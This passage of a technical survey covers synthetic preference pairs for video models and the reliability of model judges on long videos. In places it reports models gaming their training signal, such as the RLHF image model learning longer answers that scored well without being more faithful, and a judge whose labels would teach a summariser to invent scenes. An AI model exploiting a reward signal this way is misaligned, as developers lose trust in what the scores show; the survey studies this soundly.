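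The idea also works outside video. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) takes the preferred answer from a model given a text and the rejected answer from a model given an image of the same text.

### From a workout video to a finished pair

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, used this method to train video models. One of their pairs concerns a workout video, and the method produces such a pair in five steps:

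1. The researchers select a set of frames, and an image model writes a caption for each.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the captions and writes a question. Here it asked for a description of the exercise routine, with the name of each exercise and the number of repetitions.
3. LongVA, the video model they want to improve, answers from the selected frames. It listed five exercises, each with 10 to 12 repetitions.
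4. LongVA answers again from only some of those frames. This time it described two exercises, mountain climbers and walkout push-ups.
5. GPT-4o-mini checks both answers against the captions and discards the pair if something looks wrong.

The finished pair consists of the video, the question, the preferred answer with five exercises and the rejected answer with two. During training, the model learns to favour the preferred answer when it is given the video.

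For other pairs, the model gives the rejected answer after seeing irrelevant footage, meaning frames from elsewhere in the same video. Asked for the quotation below a mural, LongVA gave a long quotation from John Lewis when it had the right frames. Without them, it gave "Forward, Warrior!", which appears in another part of the video. The researchers made 10,000 pairs for LongVA from about 8,000 online videos. They made another 10,000 for a second model, LLaVA-Video, using only incomplete footage.

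### Hiding a clip among distractors

Temporal Preference Optimization (TPO) needs a model that can already handle long videos. *LongVPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model trained mainly on short videos. Such models often overlook the middle of a long input. When the researchers surrounded a short video with blank frames, accuracy dropped if the real frames were near the middle.

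The first stage of LongVPO uses 10,000 artificial long videos. The model receives a short "anchor" clip with its caption, writes a question that only this clip can answer, and gives the preferred answer. LongVPO then places the anchor at a random position among unrelated clips, and the model produces the rejected answer from those other clips. For example, if the anchor shows a man painting a door blue and another clip shows a red car, the question might be what colour the man uses. The preferred answer is "blue", and the rejected answer might be "red".

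The second stage adds 6,000 examples from real long videos, which are already divided into scenes. The video model captions each scene, using the captions of earlier scenes as context. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, uses the captions to write a question that requires several scenes to answer, and lists those scenes. The video model then writes the rejected answer from only some of the listed scenes, or from irrelevant ones.

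The paper gives two accounts of how the preferred answer was generated. The method section says the model received the full video, while the implementation details say it received only the relevant scenes. The second account gives a better reason to trust the order, since the model may overlook those scenes in a full video.

Neither stage uses human preference labels, unlike the book-summary experiment described earlier.

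### The direct preference optimization loss

Both methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which needs no separate reward model. Under the RLHF objective described earlier, the optimal model's probabilities reveal the score of each output. The score equals β · ln(p_new(y) / p_start(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given question. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels. The loss for one pair is

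L = −ln σ(β · [ln(p_new(y⁺) / p_start(y⁺)) − ln(p_new(y⁻) / p_start(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, and every probability depends on the video and the question. Before training, p_new equals p_start, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.3, the value used for LongVA, and training doubles the probability of the five-exercise answer and halves that of the two-exercise answer, the loss falls to about 0.51.

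DPO's loss depends only on how the likelihood of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it falls even if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) found that DPO often makes preferred answers less likely. TPO and LongVPO counter this by adding a second term to the loss that trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer, including any mistakes in it.

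LongVPO changes the formula in its first stage by calculating p_start from the anchor clip alone, because the starting model handles the whole sequence poorly. The model in training still receives the whole sequence.

### Results on long-video benchmarks

The table shows accuracy in percent on three video question-answering benchmarks before and after training. The Video-MME results are without subtitles. All four models are small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and no longer current.

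| Model and method | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVA, TPO | 51.3 → 54.2 | 58.8 → 61.7 | 52.6 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-Video, TPO | 58.2 → 60.1 | 70.8 → 71.1 | 63.3 → 65.6 |
| InternVL2.5, LongVPO | 62.7 → 66.6 | 67.6 → 74.1 | 61.1 → 64.6 |
| InternVideo2.5, LongVPO | 63.2 → 67.2 | 72.8 → 74.7 | 63.3 → 66.1 |

The rejected answers seem to contribute to these gains. When Li and colleagues trained LongVA only to imitate the preferred answers, it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points lower than with TPO.

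The InternVL2.5 result on Video-MME is less impressive than it looks. The starting score of 61.1 is for 512 frames per video, but the model scored 64.2 with 64 frames before LongVPO training. LongVPO therefore mostly stopped the extra frames from hurting the model on this benchmark. On the other two benchmarks, the trained model also clearly beat the original model's 64-frame scores.

An outside test of TPO found smaller and less consistent gains. In *VideoPASTA*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2025) applied TPO to four models and tested each on seven benchmarks. Scores rose in 23 of the 28 comparisons, mostly by less than two points, and fell in the other five. Kulkarni and Fazli also tested the published TPO version of LLaVA-Video, which scored 62.4 on Video-MME, the same as the original. However, they were promoting a rival method, and they used at most 32 frames per video, whereas Li and colleagues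 used 96 for Video-MME. Using fewer frames could hide an improvement in a model's ability to find the right frame, because that frame may not be in the input.

Their own experiments do support withholding evidence. They produced rejected answers by giving the model misleading instructions and far fewer frames. Training on the resulting pairs raised Qwen2.5-VL's Video-MME score from 62.2 to 64.1. When both answers used equally dense frames and only the instructions differed, the score reached just 62.4.

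### Better evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer

The construction guarantees that the model had better evidence when it produced the preferred answer, but the model can still misread that evidence or guess correctly without it. Suppose it answers correctly 70% of the time with the right footage and 40% of the time without it, and the two results are independent. Then the preferred answer is correct and the rejected one wrong in 42% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 12%. In the other 46%, both answers are right (28%) or both are wrong (18%), so the label doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one.

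One of Li and colleagues' examples probably contains a mistake. The question is about a pyramid diagram of French wine classifications. The preferred answer gives the four levels in the right order but adds that each level is a subset of the one above it, which would make the most basic wine a type of AOC wine, the highest category.

A flawed preferred answer can still be useful if it is better than the rejected one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of answers from weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument for LongVPO, acknowledging that its preferred answers "may not be perfect".

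The same mechanism can amplify differences that don't matter. Geng and colleagues also trained a smaller model on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. After training, the model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading.

Length could have a similar effect in video pairs. The preferred answer about the mural has about 60 words and the rejected one has 15. In the workout pair, the preferred answer is about 50% longer than the rejected one and includes a numbered list. Three published examples are too few to show how common this is among 10,000 pairs, but a model given more footage will often write a longer answer. Benchmarks that score only short answers wouldn't reveal that a model had become wordier.

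Training can even succeed without the visual evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a small image model on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. Both versions scored about the same on a test for invented details. These pairs came from an ordinary preference dataset, so the result doesn't show that TPO or LongVPO has this problem. A developer could check by giving both answers to a text-only model. If it usually picks the preferred answer, the wording or plausibility of the answers reveals the order.

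Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. The model learns to give the preferred answer a higher probability with the original image than with a small crop of it, so it can't satisfy this part of the training by relying on wording alone. Combined with a term that keeps preferred answers likely, this reduced the share of responses with invented details from 56% under ordinary DPO to 42%. But on another test, the model mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the image, down from 74.1%. Wang and colleagues consider this loss minor, but for summaries it would mean being more faithful to the source while covering less of it.

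*PEA-DPO* (2026) measures how much an answer depends on the image by dividing the answer's probability with the image by its probability without it, then taking the logarithm. If this value is about the same for both answers in a preference pair, the image contributes little to the model's preference.

Another approach makes the wording of the two answers more alike. According to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), pairs in the MMPR dataset are built by cutting off an answer based on an image and having the model continue it without the image. The two answers then share an opening and differ only after the cut.

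*Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs* (Vani, Jena and colleagues, 2025) changes the order of the scenes instead of removing them. GPT-4o-mini answers a question from scene captions in the correct order, then from the same captions shuffled or reversed. Because both answers are based on equally detailed captions, the pair is better suited to teaching chronology, which readers often criticised in book summaries. However, reordering the captions won't change the answer to every question.

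### How well the filters work

TPO's filter discards a pair if the rejected answer is better, the preferred answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. The filter more than doubled the gains from training. Training raised LongVA's scores on the three benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.3 points without the filter and by 2.5 to 2.9 points with it.

These results show that filtering helps, but they don't show how many bad pairs remain. The filter model receives captions rather than video, so it may approve a mistake about something the captions omit. Even a perfect filter would keep pairs in which both answers are correct and equally good. In the calculation above, up to 40% of the remaining pairs would have two correct answers.

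LongVPO instead filters out distractor clips that look too much like the anchor, because they might also answer the question. Deliberately including a similar clip lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.8% on MLVU and from 66.1% to 64.2% on LongVideoBench. An optional second filter uses a language model to check that the question is specific enough.

The first filter makes the labels cleaner but removes a difficulty common in films, where a summariser has to tell similar scenes apart. The heroine may sit at the same desk with a letter in six different scenes, for example. The second stage uses real long videos, which may restore some of this difficulty.

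Kulkarni and Fazli filtered most strictly, keeping about 7,000 of 90,000 potential pairs. They then used GPT-4o to check a sample of 200 aligned answers, each with three deliberately flawed ones, and it identified the intended type of error in 92.3% of the flawed answers. This check doesn't establish how often the preferred answers were right. Someone would have to watch the videos to determine that.

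### What the labels leave out about summaries

Only 7.5% of the questions in LongVA's training data ask for a summary. Most ask for something narrower, such as what an object is or why something happened. Training on them can teach a model to look for evidence in the video, which a good summary requires, but summarising also requires deciding which events to include.

The workout pair almost teaches coverage, because the rejected answer omits three of the five exercises. But the question specifies what to include, and the video displays a list of the exercises, while a film has no comparable list. Suppose a model given the whole film writes a summary mostly about a comic subplot, and the same model given half the film writes one about the letter. The construction ranks the first summary higher, even if everyone who has seen the film would choose the second.

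If the model writes two faithful summaries from the whole film and they differ only in emphasis, this method can't label one as better. Both are based on the same evidence, so someone has to judge which events matter more. In LongVPO, a language model does choose which scenes are relevant, but only to a question it wrote itself.

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, also object that answers produced from altered images can differ from the mistakes a model makes in normal use. They instead sample several answers to the same unaltered input and score them against a checklist of essential and additional points, each weighted from 1 to 3. Training on the resulting pairs raised a model's average on three image benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7, while training on pairs selected only by whether the final answer was correct lowered it to 75.8.

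A checklist can state what a good answer should include, but a model has to score the answers against it, so the order of each pair is no longer known by construction. Models also write the checklists, though for films the checklist could instead be the viewers' list of important facts suggested earlier.

Such a list could also improve the original construction. If viewers say the piano scene in minute 85 is essential, the developer can remove it and have the model summarise the rest. The summary will probably say that the heroine burned the letter, and the label will then reflect a human judgment about what matters. Researchers also use deliberately worsened answers like this one to test model judges.

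## Models that judge video in place of human raters

A developer who can't pay people to watch films can have a model compare summaries of the films instead. The model receives still frames from the film, the speech as a transcript or audio, the user's request and two summaries, and it judges which summary is better. The developer can record that judgment as a preference label or use the model's scores directly as the reward in training.

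*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts these models by what they produce. A discriminative reward model gives each answer a score, and developers train the model with the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier. A generative model writes an assessment and names the better answer, while a semi-scalar model writes a critique and then gives a score. Answer order does not affect a model that scores answers separately, but a judge that compares them side by side often favours one position.

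Model judges rarely receive every frame. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained the reward models in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* on at most 180 frames per video. For a 90-minute film, that would be one frame every 30 seconds, so a ten-second shot would have about a one-in-three chance of appearing in the input. A model judge therefore has a partial view too, although its frames come from the whole film.

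### Giving the reward model facts about the picture

An early attempt to fill such gaps used still images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 preference labels on answers about pictures for about $3,000. Raters chose the answer with fewer invented details and considered helpfulness only to break ties.

The raters could see the pictures, so the weak point was the reward model. The researchers had built it from the same kind of image model they wanted to correct, and it often missed invented details. Under ordinary RLHF, the model in training learned to write longer answers, which scored well but were no more faithful to the picture.

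The researchers then gave the reward model extra text about each picture, both during training and when it scored answers. This text was five captions or, for some questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. If the captions describe a parked motorcycle and an answer describes its rider, the reward model can find the conflict by comparing the two texts, even if it misreads the picture.

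| Training | General answer quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding invented details (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing but no more faithful. The added facts seem to have improved faithfulness, but that version of training also penalised long answers and wrong choices on questions with a known answer, so the captions may not explain the whole gain. The faithfulness test has only 96 questions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can do well on it.

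For a film, the captions would be replaced by a list of important facts written by someone who has watched it. That list would omit far more than five captions of one picture do, so a reward model that treated every unlisted event as invented would penalize summaries for including true details.

### Where the correct verdicts come from

To test a judge, researchers need pairs of responses in which they already know the better one. The easiest way to get these pairs is to use questions with an answer key. For their benchmark VURB, published in May 2026, Wei and colleagues had five models reason through questions from existing video tests. They paired a response that reached the right answer with one that reached a wrong answer, and kept only pairs in which the two were similar in length. Three people then removed pairs in which the reasoning didn't fit the final answer, which left 2,100 of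 2,450. The 440 videos last from under a minute to an hour, but only 15% exceed five minutes.

VideoRewardBench contains 1,563 pairs of responses about videos of up to ten minutes, 60% of which last a minute or less. Zhang and colleagues took the labels for 929 pairs from answer keys, and people checked the reasoning in the longer responses. For 283 pairs of open-ended answers, including detailed video descriptions, three people voted on which was better. For the other 351 pairs, which concern unsafe requests, an automatic safety score suggested the label and three people voted on it.

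In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) used models to produce the answers and their ratings. A generator model received a video, a request and a good answer, and wrote worse answers meant to deserve ratings from 4 down to 1. An evaluator model then rated each one. If the rating was too far from the intended one, the generator revised the answer using the evaluator's comments. This produced 103,825 rated answers, which the researchers used to train judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

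To check the labels, two people compared 250 pairs of answers, each with one answer intended to rate 2 and one intended to rate 3, the ratings where the generator and evaluator disagreed most often. The two people agreed on 94.8% of the pairs, and each matched the intended order on more than 92%. This is good evidence that the ordering is usually right, although the annotators had both the video and a detailed description of it.

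### Scores on short videos

Most judges did poorly on the two benchmarks based largely on answer keys. The best model in the original VideoRewardBench tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 63.6% of pairs, and GPT-4o on 57.0%. Gemini scored 70.7% on open-ended answers but only 55.9% on short ones, most of which answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers had removed short-answer questions that a small video model could answer, so the remaining ones were unusually likely to mislead similar models. Many open models scored below 50% on these short answers.

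On VURB, the researchers' own discriminative model, VideoDRM, came first with 63.8%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 62.9%. This ranking is less meaningful than it looks because not all judges were scored the same way. Judges that compare two answers side by side gave eight verdicts per pair, with the answers in random order, and got credit only if they chose the right answer more often than the wrong one, so a 4–4 tie counted as a mistake. Such a judge would get credit for about 36% of pairs by guessing at random, while a model like VideoDRM, which scores each answer once, would get 50%.

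A judge with this accuracy can still be useful. When VideoDRM chose from eight answers to each question from a detective-style video test, 63.5% of its picks were right, compared with 44.7% for a single answer. The researchers left out questions where the candidates were all right or all wrong, and part of VideoDRM's training data came from the same dataset.

The scores in VideoJudge are much higher, but they depend on where the pairs came from. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 98.6% on pairs produced by the same procedure as its training data and 87.5% on a separate benchmark based on human preferences. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about ten times larger and has no special training as a judge, scored 93.2% and 89.8%. Some of the small judge's lead on the first test may come from having learned how the generator writes bad answers.

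Waheed and colleagues also gave text-only judges a detailed description of each video. The results only partly support their conclusion that judges need the video itself. On questions about long videos, a text-only judge with 8 billion parameters rated right answers above wrong ones more often than a video judge with 7 billion (scores of 0.64 and 0.57). The 72-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions, so the text-only judge benefited from a much stronger model's view of the video. Video judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters did better than both.

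Training on short videos can make a judge worse at long ones. When Wei and colleagues trained their discriminative model only on video pairs, its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 67.5% on general questions but fell from 57.1% to 51.7% on long videos. Adding 210,000 pairs about still images raised the long-video score to 62.2%.

### A test with 100 hours of video

Islam and Song (September 2026) tested judges on far longer material in *PLAYLISTEVAL*. They collected about 100 hours of YouTube videos in each of seven subject areas, such as history, drama and podcasts. A judge compared two answers to a question whose evidence was in two different places in those 100 hours.

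The questions identify people and objects only by their surroundings, so a judge has to find the scene to know who or what the question is about. One question connects a digit on a cheque for 75 million East German marks with the number of "no" votes on a scoreboard in another part of the collection. A Gemini model wrote each question and a correct answer of about 235 words. It then wrote four progressively worse answers by changing visual details such as colours, gestures and objects, so that, in principle, a judge could not find the errors from a transcript.

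The same Gemini model then tried to answer each question from the transcript alone, and both it and a GPT model tried from memory. A model from a different company graded these answers against the correct one. The researchers rejected a question if Gemini answered it correctly from the transcript or if both models did so from memory. Another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, watched the two relevant segments and had to rank the wrong answers in the intended order. It was also given notes on the planted errors, so this step confirmed only that the errors were visible to a model that had been told what to look for. Finally, the researchers kept only the pairs that at least one of two weak judges got wrong. The finished benchmark has 630 pairs and cost $352 in model fees.

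No judge could process 100 hours of video at once, so a search system ranked all the 30-second pieces by their similarity to the question. It gave the judges two frames from each of the 64 most similar pieces, along with the sound or transcript of those pieces. These 64 pieces total 32 minutes, about half a percent of the collection. For comparison, the researchers also sampled 128 frames evenly from the whole collection.

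| Judge | Accuracy with searched frames | Accuracy with evenly spread frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 73.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 59.7% | 49.2% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| VideoJudge-3B | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 47.8% | 49.0% |

With 630 pairs, each score has a margin of error of three to four points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. The last three judges in the table were trained specifically as judges, mostly on images and short videos, and did no better than guessing. One of them is the VideoJudge model that scored 98.6% on its own kind of pairs. Newer models may do better. Among seven judges with published scores on a test of long-video understanding, those scores correlated at 0.96 with judging accuracy, so progress on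 one should bring progress on the other.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the evidence

In the right-hand column of the table, Gemini-3.7-Flash was right 71% of the time, only 4.4 points less than with the search system. This is surprising because the model usually had no frame of the evidence for a question. The evidence fills between 2 and 15 minutes, but spreading 128 frames over 100 hours leaves about 47 minutes between frames, and most videos in a collection of this kind contribute few frames or none.

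Most of the judge's advantage over guessing must have come from something else. It may have memorized popular videos in training, or the altered answers may sound less natural than the original. The benchmark's check for such clues was weak. Two models ranked all five answers without the video, and the researchers rejected a set only if both models recovered the exact order out of 120 possible orders. Both models could pick out the correct answer every time, and a set would still pass if either model confused two of the bad ones. The models didn't receive the transcript either, so the check can't rule out clues in the transcript.

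Length is another clue. The longer answer was better in only 41.7% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would score about 58%. Nine of the 17 judges did worse than that. Removing the frames but keeping the transcript lowered the judges' scores by only two to seven points. If the answers differed only in visible details and contained no other clues, every judge would score about 50% without frames.

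The judges' failures on this benchmark are still informative, because clues in the wording can only make the task easier. The best judge's score of 75.4% is therefore a generous estimate of how well it could check visual claims in 100 hours of video.

### Why the judges failed

Islam and Song traced the causes of mistakes that the strongest judges had made on 100 pairs. In about three quarters of the cases, the judge never received the decisive evidence. The search missed it in about 61% of cases, and in another 15% the search found the right 30 seconds, but neither of the two frames showed the decisive moment. The remaining mistakes were mostly errors in reasoning (16%) or in reading a frame (6%), such as misreading a thermometer inside a roast bird.

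One of the missed moments was an on-screen label that read "spiny dogfish". A different species appeared in an unrelated passage of the transcript, and the four strongest judges all chose the wrong answer. A developer who took their majority vote would have recorded that wrong answer.

Searching was difficult because each question needed two video segments as evidence. The best search system placed both segments in its top ten results for 37.9% of questions, and at least one of them for 79.0%. Giving the judge more reasoning or sharper frames didn't make up for missing evidence. For one small Gemini model, raising the reasoning setting from "low" to "high" increased accuracy from 59.2% to 59.7%, and sharper frames added 1.3 points at twice the cost.

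The researchers also tested three judges on smaller collections. With only the two relevant segments, about an hour of video, Qwen-3.7-Flash scored 73.6%, compared with 67.5% on the full 100 hours. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 4.4 points lower on the full collection, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 3.2 points lower. The drops were much larger with evenly spread frames, including 13.7 points for Gemma.

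In the one-hour condition, the closest to a feature film, the best of the three judges was wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. Letting the small Gemini model search the video raised its score by only two points, to 65.9%.

The order of the answers also affected the verdicts. When the researchers repeated the test with the two answers swapped, Gemini-3.7-Flash was right in both orders on 65.2% of pairs, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on 35.1%. Gemma picked the same position both times in almost half of the pairs, so its verdicts on those pairs depended more on position than on content. A developer can easily detect this by asking the judge in both orders and discarding labels that change, but a judge that lacks the evidence can still give the same wrong answer both times.

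### The human score of 93%

Islam and Song compare the best judge's 75.4% with a human score of 93.0%. The human score is the share of individual ratings that matched the intended label on 152 of the pairs, each judged by three online workers. The workers' majority vote agreed with the benchmark on 147 of those pairs.

The workers watched only short clips, not the full 100 hours of video. Qwen-3.7-Plus took these clips from the two correct segments, selecting ones that matched the question and each sentence of the correct answer. The workers also saw the differences between the two answers underlined. Even so, the 456 ratings took 87 hours, or about 11 minutes each.

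People may be better at checking visual details, but they also received the right evidence, which the judges lacked in most of the errors examined, so the comparison combines two advantages. A fairer test would give a model judge the same clips and underlining, and its score could then be much closer to 93%.

The workers also saw only evidence that a model had chosen to fit the answer the benchmark treats as correct, and the same model had earlier helped approve that answer. One clip is usually enough to check the colour of a coat or the text on a label. But to judge the claim that the heroine burned the letter, a worker would need the piano scene as well as the clip of her saying so. The study is good evidence that the labels agree with the selected moments, but it can't rule out contradictory evidence elsewhere in the video.

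### Testing whether a judge uses the picture

A judge can reach a respectable score by preferring the more natural answer, so developers need a separate test of whether its verdicts depend on what the picture shows. The results of simply removing the picture are hard to interpret, because judges can react partly to whether there is a picture at all. Four commercial judges did so in tests by Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), reported in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. They changed their verdict in 77% of cases when they received a blank image, and in only 57% when they received the wrong image.

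A more direct test changes one fact in the picture. For example, a bar chart might show 40 for 2020 while an explanation says 60. A judge that uses the chart should reject the explanation. The researcher then edits the chart to show 60, leaves the explanation unchanged, and asks the judge again. The judge should now accept the explanation.

The result is the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS):

VGS = P(verdict changes after the edit) − P(verdict changes after a harmless change)

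The harmless change re-saves the picture without altering its content, so the subtraction removes verdict changes that the content doesn't justify. A judge that ignores the picture scores 0, and one that follows it perfectly scores 1. The score measures whether a judge uses the picture, not whether its verdicts are right, so a judge that is always wrong also scores 1 because its verdict changes whenever the correct one does.

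Another test leaves the picture as it is. The judge scores the correct explanation, which says 40, and the false one, which says 60. The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) is how often the correct one gets the higher score:

GEDR = P(correct explanation scores higher than the false one, original picture)

If the two explanations are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the picture will succeed at most half the time. A GEDR clearly above 50% is therefore evidence that the judge is using the picture.

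### Why a low score can be a false alarm

Suppose a judge reads the bar correctly on 80 of 100 original charts. After the edit, it reads the new value correctly on only 50, perhaps because the change is small or the new value is unexpected. A harmless change alters its verdict on 4 charts. Its GEDR is 0.80 and its VGS is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. An auditor who saw only the VGS might conclude that the judge ignores the picture half the time, although it reads 80% of the unedited charts correctly.

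Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound. A verdict can't follow an edit that doesn't change how the judge reads the picture, so a low VGS may come from a judge that ignores pictures or from an edit that had no effect on its reading. The two scores together give the size of the gap:

accuracy on originals − accuracy on edited pictures = (GEDR − VGS) − P(verdict changes after a harmless change)

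In the example, this is (0.80 − 0.46) − 0.04 = 0.30, which matches the drop from 80 charts to 50. The formula assumes that the verdict depends on one visual fact, that the explanations are equally plausible as text, and that the judge never misreads the original as showing the false value.

The researchers tested nine judges on four sets of still images, for 36 combinations. GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of them. In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 but GEDR was above 0.50, so an auditor who rejected judges for a low VGS would have wrongly concluded that these judges weren't using the image. On the two larger sets, a typical judge followed only about 54% of the edits to features it could read in the original image.

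In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false explanation in all 22 questions of a science set, for a GEDR of 1.00. Its VGS was 0.00, because its verdict never followed the edit. Even a judge that guessed right 64% of the time from the text alone, the highest rate the researchers observed, would have well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all 22 right. The model may still have noticed the edits, because the judges' scores on this set sometimes moved after an edit, but not enough to change the verdict.

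The term "false alarm" may also be too reassuring. An edit can fail because the judge doesn't notice it or because the judge's expectations outweigh what the picture shows, and the formula can't separate these causes. The second would be a serious fault in judging film summaries, where the errors that matter most are plausible ones. A judge that reads ordinary scenes correctly might still accept the burned letter because the dialogue supports it. A low VGS alongside a high GEDR rules out a judge that ignores the picture, but a developer should still test cases in which the picture conflicts with the expected story.

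Neither score predicted how well the judges chose among several answers. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected a visually wrong answer 11% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision 71%. VisualPRM-8B did so 42% of the time, although it had the second-highest average VGS of the nine. Most of these judges are older models, and a more recent one, Gemini-3.5-Flash, had the highest average on both tests (VGS 0.70, GEDR 0.87).

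Frame sampling is another source of false alarms with video. If a judge receives one frame every 30 seconds and the test concerns a ten-second scene, then in two thirds of cases its input contains no frame of the scene, and editing the scene doesn't change that input. Even a judge that read every frame perfectly would have a VGS of only about 0.33. If it guessed whenever the scene was missing, its GEDR would be about 0.67. To measure how much of the problem lies in finding the evidence, a developer could run both tests twice, once with the usual frames and once with frames that are certain to include the scene, and compare the results.

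### What people still have to do

Models can draft the criteria for comparing summaries. Waheed and colleagues trained a small judge to write separate criteria for each request, and people preferred its criteria to those of several larger models. But someone still has to decide whether an invented scene is worse than a missing one, which depends on what the summary is for. Sun's team made a similar choice when they told raters to put honesty before helpfulness. To test whether a judge follows such a choice, a developer needs pairs of summaries in which one invents a scene and the other omits one, labeled by people who know the film.

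People also have to check samples of the judge's verdicts. If a judge is right about 75% of the time, checking 100 pairs gives an estimate of its accuracy to within about 8.5 percentage points, and checking 400 gives one to within about 4. Five summaries of a film make ten pairs, so 400 pairs would take 40 films and 60 hours of viewing, plus the time to check the summaries. Pairs about the same film tend to share errors, so the true margin would be wider. Labelling the whole training set by hand would still take far more viewing.

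As with AI-assisted raters, high overall accuracy can hide a systematic error. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain an invented scene, and the judge is right on 40% of those and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but it picks the output with the invented scene in 60% of the pairs that contain one, and a model trained on its labels would learn to invent scenes. The person who checks the sample should record the kind of error in each pair and calculate the judge's accuracy for each kind. PlaylistEval can't provide these figures for omissions or misplaced emphasis, because its wrong answers differ from the right ones in planted visual details.

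Tests of whether a judge uses the picture also need verified material. Khanbayov and Kurban had people check 50 edited examples from each of their two larger image sets, and all 100 were valid. They dropped another set because only 70% passed after seven rounds of corrections, below the 95% they had required in advance. For a film, someone would have to confirm that the original claim is true, that the altered one is false, and that no other scene reveals the answer.

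A judge that passes these checks can become unreliable as the summariser changes. The reward model in the 2023 image study was trained on answers written before RLHF, and during RLHF the answering model learned to write longer answers, which scored well. A developer who trains against a model judge would need people who know the films to label samples of the summariser's latest outputs.
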